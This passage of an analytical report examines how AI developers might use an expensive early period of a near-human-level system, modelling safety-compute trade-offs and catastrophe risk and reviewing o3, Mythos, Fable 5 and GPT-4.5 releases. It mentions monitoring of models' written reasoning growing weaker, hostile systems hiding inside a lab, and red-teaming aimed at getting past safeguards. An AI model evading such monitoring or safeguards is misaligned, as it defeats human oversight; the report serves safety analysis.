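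Switching to new cryptography is slow even when a replacement is ready. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. US federal agencies have until 2030. Eight months' warning might therefore be enough for the two companies that made the discovery, but not for most of the organisations that rely on the same cryptography.

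Scarcity also had little to do with the case. Anthropic and OpenAI don't say what the models cost to run, and one discovery was enough to create the danger, however few copies were running. Secrecy contained that danger. A developer could give leaders the same warning about a cheap system by delaying its release, though it would lose more sales. The companies also did not take the discovery as a reason to slow down, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding similar weaknesses.

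### How much risk extra safety work might remove

Gan estimated what more safety research could do in a single laboratory, using the same 18-month takeoff and much the same hazard model as the work on competing laboratories. A regulator chooses how the laboratory divides its compute, and no rival responds. At full speed, safety research gets 5 per cent of the compute and customers get 45 per cent.

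Half of the laboratory's safety learning needs no compute of its own. It comes, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s, so the speed of learning compared with full speed is

1/2 + 1/2 × √(s / 5%)

Doubling the safety share of compute to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it to 14.8 per cent speeds it up by 36 per cent. If the extra compute comes from customers, they lose 22 per cent of their compute. Gan counts this as an 11.5 per cent loss in the value of their services, because the least valuable uses are cut first.

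| Plan | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| More safety throughout | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| More safety early, with one change of shares | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| More safety early, with up to eleven changes | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

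Customers lose the same amount overall under each of the last three plans, so the difference between 57.7 and 51 per cent comes entirely from timing. Early safety work achieves more because each piece of knowledge reduces all the danger that comes after it. Giving a given share of the chips to safety also takes less from customers early on, when the laboratory has less compute and weaker models than it will later.

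In Gan's model, takeoff begins when AI can automate coding, and three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability gains. Because progress accelerates, a laboratory at full speed reaches the halfway point only in about month 15. If the $600 system marked the start of takeoff, the expensive window would end by month 8, when the system becomes cheaper than an engineer and only about 5 per cent of the danger has passed.

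Gan's formulas also give the effect of a burst of safety work limited to those eight months. Suppose the laboratory gives safety a third of its compute until month 8, all of it taken from customers, and then returns to 5 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 56 per cent, and customers lose about 9 per cent of the value of their services over the 18 months. That is slightly safer than giving safety 14.8 per cent throughout, and customers lose less.

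These numbers illustrate the argument and are not forecasts, because they rest on the same assumptions as Gan's work on competing laboratories. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the best early plan lowers it to about 14 per cent. If a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 50 per cent rather than the assumed 40, the best early plan leaves a risk of 58 per cent instead of 51.

With Gan's value for the productivity of safety research, the eight-month burst cuts all later danger by 42 per cent. If the research were a tenth as productive, the same burst would cut it by only about 5 per cent.

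The model also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because an AI system that is still under control by then can help make its successors safe. In a variant where the danger continues, a fixed plan that costs customers the same 11.5 per cent leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. Safety work during the window would then only postpone the catastrophe, unless much more work followed.

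### Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

A regulator could take the extra safety compute from capability research instead. Each percentage point moved this way delays the end of the takeoff by about 0.11 months and reduces danger by 25 per cent more than a point taken from customers, because safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees up when it ends.

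Whether safety research should take compute from customers or from capability research depends on whether customers could use those chips. If they could, finishing would raise the value of their services by 64 per cent, so delay would forgo a lot of value, and Gan finds that customers should give up the compute. If the chips were built for training and suit customers badly, finishing adds only 13 per cent, and the compute should come from capability research. In that case, the best fixed plan cuts capability research to 40.7 per cent of compute, gives safety 14.3 per cent and leaves customers with their 45 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is then 54.8 per cent, about three points lower than if customers had given up the compute.

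The answer also depends on the share of compute that capability research starts with. A laboratory that gives it a large share loses little speed by giving up one percentage point. Above a share of about 64 per cent, the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research, even if customers could use every chip it frees. Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2026 is at least 73 per cent, so Gan concludes that extra safety work there should draw on capability research. That conclusion is shaky because the figure also includes compute for free users and internal use.

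This answer also changes if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes. Slowing capability research then adds more danger than the extra learning removes, so customers are nearly always the better source.

### How soon research pays off

In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces danger as soon as researchers acquire it, but real projects take longer to have that effect. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but over the past year has moved toward research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems the team could solve directly.

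The window's usefulness depends heavily on where in that range the delay falls. If each finding takes six months to put to use, work done at the end of the eight months starts to help in month 14 of Gan's takeoff, when about four fifths of the danger is still to come. If findings take 18 months, the takeoff is over before the first one helps.

A developer would therefore get the most from tools it had built before the period began. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one candidate, a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. Adapting such a tool to a new system should take much less time than inventing it.

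However, some older tools are getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. A team that spent its eight months learning to read the $600 system's written reasoning might find that skill much less useful on the next model.

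### When safety is most expensive

One analyst of AI risk expects the "safety tax", the investment needed to keep AI safe, to be low for systems about as capable as people. Such a system would struggle to gain power of its own or to run a rival AI laboratory in secret, and a company looking for a hostile system among its own would have a good chance of finding it. The analyst expects the tax to peak when systems are somewhat more capable than people and AI may have sped up capability research far more than safety research. It should be fairly low again for AI far beyond human ability, because by then researchers, helped by AI, will have worked out much of the theory.

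If that is right, the expensive window comes before the most dangerous period. Mistakes made during it would be easier to survive, and it would be useful mainly for preparation. Gan's result about early work also suggests this. The analyst, who is not very confident in this view, also wants political work in the early period so that governments and companies can agree to accept a high safety tax later. A developer could contribute by sharing with officials and rivals what it learned from the $600 system.

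The idea of a system "about as capable as people" is the weak point, because a system that is merely competent as an engineer might be far better than people at something dangerous. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses had not yet reached the market. The safety tax may therefore be high in some fields while still low in most. AI may also do worse on safety research than on other work, so a developer can't assume that a system able to replace its engineers could also replace its safety researchers.

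### What limits the work

A high price also limits what safety researchers can learn. At $600 an hour, $6 million buys 10,000 hours of testing. Suppose researchers see no serious incident in that time. By the statistical "rule of three", they can be 95 per cent confident only that incidents happen less than about once in 3,300 hours. At that rate, 100,000 copies running around the clock would cause about 720 incidents a day. To show with the same confidence that incidents happen less than once in 100,000 hours, the researchers would need 300,000 hours without one, which would cost $180 million at $600 an hour but $18 million at $60.

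Safety researchers can learn more from a limited budget by testing the system in situations where it is most likely to misbehave, or by examining its internal activity instead of waiting for a visible incident. But both methods depend on guessing correctly what to look for, and failures nobody has thought of take long, ordinary use to discover.

Money can't shorten all of the work either. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an in-house method for getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom the company rewards for finding gaps in those safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October, nearly three months early, but the project still took seven and a half months. Anthropic made the comparison using results from outside contests held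 between 20 April and 11 September, and more chips would not have shortened that period. Eight months is enough for one project like this, or for several at once with enough people to run them.

If the version that goes on sale is a distilled model, test questions, monitoring software and experience in investigating incidents should mostly carry over to it, but a finding that the $600 system never deletes a customer's files may not. The cheaper model also might not exist until the seventh month. If its developer wanted six weeks to test it before release, it would have to finish the model two weeks earlier, or delay sales even though the price had already fallen below an engineer's wage.

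## Checking the forecast against how developers have used costly models

OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, when it sold a different version of its o3 model from the one it had demonstrated four months earlier. o3 is one of four cases in which a developer had to decide what to do with a costly or scarce model. None of the models was an undisputed human-level system, so each case is only a partial test of the forecast. If developers use an expensive period to cut costs, a cheaper version should follow quickly, with little time for testing. If they use it for safety, they should limit access to the costly model while people study it.

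### OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI showed an unreleased version of o3 solving ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Most people find these puzzles easy, but GPT-4o had solved only 5 per cent. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7 per cent of 100 private puzzles when it made six attempts at each, and 87.5 per cent when it made 1,024.

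ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, had paid people about $5 a puzzle. It now estimates that o3 cost $26 a puzzle with six attempts, about five times as much as a person. That is the same ratio as between the $600 system and the $120 engineer. With 1,024 attempts, o3 cost $4,560 a puzzle, about 900 times as much as a person.

These estimates have changed a great deal because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the bill for the larger run was undisclosed. The first estimate for that run was about $3,400 a puzzle, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of a more expensive model, o1-pro, and the estimate rose to around $30,000, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you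 think*. In December 2025 it switched again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for o3-pro. All three estimates use the same count of about 57 million tokens per puzzle and differ only in the assumed price per token.

The starting ratio R for the top score could therefore be anywhere from about 700 to nearly 7,000. If the price fell tenfold a year, the window would last 34 to 46 months. The price fell much faster. In December 2025 Willison quoted ARC Prize's result for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5 per cent at $11.64 a puzzle. ARC Prize called this a 390-fold improvement in a year, but the price was still more than twice what a person cost.

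The much cheaper way to solve the puzzles came with a new model, GPT-5.2, not from cutting the cost of the old one. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" on 1 December 2025, soon after Google launched Gemini 3. He told employees to put off plans for advertising in ChatGPT and concentrate on improving the models. OpenAI executives denied that they had rushed GPT-5.2. In this case, competition led OpenAI to move staff towards capability research.

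On the day it demonstrated o3, OpenAI invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access. On 31 January 2025 it released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, eleven days after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's earlier o1. In February OpenAI put a version of o3 into a research tool, at first only for subscribers paying $200 a month. That month Altman also announced that o3 would be part of GPT-5 rather than a separate product, but he reversed that decision in April, four months after the demonstration. By then Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led a popular ranking based on users' votes.

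The o3 that went on sale at an ordinary price on 16 April was a different model from the one OpenAI had demonstrated in December, and it did not match that version's ability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the changes that OpenAI confirmed: the new version could read images, was tuned for chat and other products, and could not use as much compute per question. It scored 41 per cent on the private puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. Some of the drop from the December results may come from training, because the demonstration version had trained directly on ARC-AGI's public puzzles.

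On 10 June, eight weeks after releasing o3, OpenAI cut the model's price by 80 per cent, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. The company said that the model was the same and that engineers had made the software that runs it more efficient, which is cost reduction in the strict sense.

Safety testers had less time than the full four months. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models, whereas some GPT-4 testers had six months. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough as OpenAI came under pressure to release models quickly. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

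OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation helps much less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. METR, which had access to o3 for about three weeks before its release, also described its evaluation as short. Although work on an early version lasted four months, outsiders had less time than that with the product.

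### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model for two months in 2026, much as Ord hoped would happen with an expensive system, but its stated reason was the risk of cyberattacks, not price. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could use the model to find such flaws too, so Anthropic gave access only to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

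In the model's safety report, Anthropic said it made the decision because of the large increase in capabilities. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes Anthropic as writing that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", meaning that its safety framework did not require the limits.

The price was high for a language model, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Even so, excluding input costs, an hour of the $120 engineer's time would pay for nearly a million tokens of the model's output. The model was probably cheaper than a person for most of the software work it could do. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use to the project, which suggests that running costs were not the main reason for limiting access.

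Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. They were finding flaws faster than anyone could confirm and repair them, so Anthropic planned to shift its support towards repairs. It also invited about 150 more organisations to join. This is good evidence that limited access can give defenders a useful start, although the work made other people's software safer rather than the model itself.

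Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that releasing such a model to everyone would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public, and in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* it judged its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic had written that the safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, but it gave up some precision for Fable 5. Filters pass most requests about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to an older and weaker model, even when the requests are harmless. Anthropic said it set the filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The filters activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Approved users could use Mythos 5, the same model with some of the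 filters removed.

Much of this safety work took place just before the release. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from various teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Internal teams, outside companies and two governments spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic could not sell the model widely until the safeguards worked, so in this case safety work also helped it earn revenue.

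Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 per cent less than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic described it as comparable to that model or somewhat stronger. It arrived nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, on the same day as the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a November price cut to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, along with up to 30 per cent faster output. With that cut, the price per token fell at a rate of about sevenfold a year over the seven months from April.

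On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' method more than 99 per cent of the time. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A developer that chooses speed can thus lose nearly three weeks of sales if officials are not satisfied.

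### How soon a rival matched Mythos Preview

In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was much closer than that, and released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, going by the date in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

Mythos Preview did slightly better than GPT-5.5 in the UK institute's tests on hacking tasks, described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Six of the tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 completed five. GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed. A later version of Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with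 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before.

GPT-5.5 was also far cheaper, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. SecurityBrief Asia reports that OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high but not critical, and sold it with tighter controls on hacking. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted for almost seven weeks after GPT-5.5 went on sale. Read strictly, the race models predict that Anthropic would relax its limits as soon as a close rival went on sale, so the delay is some evidence that a developer can hold back for a while.

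Anthropic gave up less than it might seem by limiting customers' access to Mythos Preview. It kept selling its Opus models to everyone, and its own staff could use Mythos Preview. In a risk report, Anthropic described heavy in-house use for "coding, data generation, and other agentic use cases". Some of that data may have gone into training a cheaper model, though the company has not said so. The limits did not apply to this in-house use, which may have been the model's most valuable use.

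### In-house models and famous mathematical problems

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had models stronger than those the public could use, and some of these models were used for mathematics. GeekRadar reported in December that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional spaces. In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The Anthropic model was not strictly in-house, since at least one outside company could use it.

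Neither company has published what these models cost to run. But a high cost matters little here, because one correct proof is enough. If an unreleased model cost ten times as much per token as customers pay for Fable 5.2, a million dollars would still buy 2.5 billion tokens of output, a little under half of what o3 used on its 100 puzzles. Companies of this size can easily afford a million dollars for a result that makes the news around the world.

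Proofs also serve as a competitive test of ability. In September, twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, complained that AI companies were treating famous problems as a benchmark. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s about whether certain algebraic calculations are inherently slow. The proofs appeared within a day of each other, so any lead either company had in this field was very short.

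One mathematical project did involve a model that soon went on sale. While testing Fable 5.2 before its release, Anthropic used it to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours. A team of agents had taken 11 days to do the same in September. Anthropic doesn't say how many agents worked in the shorter run, so it may not have used less compute. Fable 5.2 was available to customers on 9 November at a lower price than its predecessor.

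Developers also use scarce systems for mathematics, although this work overlaps with capability research when they learn from it how to train better models. The amount of compute visibly spent on it is probably small. Using the $600-an-hour system for 50,000 hours on famous problems would cost a developer $30 million.

Anthropic paused general release over misuse, but that explains its limits only from the end of November. The model behind the Aaronson-Ambainis proof was already in use several weeks earlier.

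### GPT-4.5 as a counter-case

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 very large and compute-intensive, and warned at launch that it might stop offering the model to software developers. Altman said the company had run out of chips, so subscribers to the $200 plan got the model before those on cheaper plans.

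OpenAI spent little time making GPT-4.5 cheaper. On 14 April 2025 it introduced GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers in July. It said that GPT-4.1 gave similar or better results on many important tasks at a much lower cost, and that it needed the chips for future models. ChatGPT subscribers kept GPT-4.5 for longer.

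GPT-4.5 is consistent with the forecast that developers will hurry to lower prices, since customers still got a cheaper product in under seven weeks. But it is evidence against the narrower idea that they will do so by working on the costly system itself. If another model does most of the same work for a thirtieth of the price, a developer has little reason to make the big one efficient. GPT-4.5 was also easy to abandon because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three days earlier at $3 and $15, was better at programming. A developer with the only system able to replace an engineer would have much more reason to keep it and bring its cost down.

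### Comparing the four cases

Prices in the table are per million input and output tokens unless it gives another unit.

| Case | Cost when first shown | Time until a cheaper version | Known uses in between | Nearest rivals | Stated reason for limits or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (December 2024) | $26 or $4,560 a puzzle, compared with $5 for a person | 6 weeks for o3-mini, 4 months for a weaker o3, 6 months for the 80% price cut | Safety testing, a premium research tool, smaller models | DeepSeek and Google within about three months, though not on these puzzles | Safety testing, then a plan to include it in GPT-5 |
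| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | $25 and $125 | 9 weeks | Finding software flaws, building filters, in-house coding and data generation | GPT-5.5 close behind in two weeks | Misuse in cyberattacks |
| Models used for mathematics (late 2026) | Not published | Fable 5.2 within weeks, unknown for the others | Proofs of famous problems, other research | Same result from both companies within a day | Misuse, for Anthropic's pause from late November |
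| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | $75 and $150 | Under 7 weeks, through a different model | Sales at the full price | Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days earlier | Too few chips |

In every case where prices can be tracked, a cheaper option went on sale within about two months, although o3-mini and GPT-4.1 were different models rather than cheaper copies. That is much shorter than the eight months for which the $600 system would stay too expensive. The comparison is loose, because only o3 clearly cost more than a person for the same task. Each of the others had a large market as soon as it was ready to sell, so its developer gave up more by waiting than the developer of the $600 system would.

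We can learn little from the prices about how developers divided their staff between safety and cutting costs. Anthropic has said that it doubled its safeguards team before the Fable 5 launch, but not how large the team became or how many other people were cutting costs. As *Behold Mythos!* points out, it also kept the model's size, design and training methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5 was cheaper to run than Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had a 70 per cent margin at $25, its cost was $7.50, and it could have charged $10 without improving efficiency. Epoch AI had to combine training and research for OpenAI because it is not known how the company separates them.

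A developer can also have both safety and commercial reasons for limiting a release. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic expected very high demand and planned to remove the model from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks, until it had enough capacity. If it was that short of chips in June, it may not have been able to serve everyone in April either. Commercial reasons may also partly explain the timing of the release. It came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026), and a successful launch would have helped the sale. One of the filters also served both purposes. It stops rivals from training their own models on Fable 5's answers, which protects Anthropic's business and, according to Anthropic, helps keep dangerous abilities from spreading without safeguards.

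Anthropic's choice of partners is better evidence of its motive than its announcement. It gave early access to organisations whose software many people depend on, including volunteers who maintain free software and could never have paid $125 per million tokens. If it had only been rationing chips, it would have sold access to the highest bidders. Fear of misuse was therefore probably a real reason for the limits in April, though it may not have determined when they ended.

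Four famous cases from two companies are not a fair sample either. They are famous because a developer showed off a result, published a high price or announced that a model was dangerous. The sample leaves out any costly model that a developer made cheap before outsiders heard of it, so cost-cutting looks rarer than it is. Restraint also looks rarer than it is, because the sample leaves out any model that a developer quietly held back for a year after it failed a safety test. A fairer test would start from every frontier model that developers finished training and the date their staff began using it, but developers seldom publish that date.
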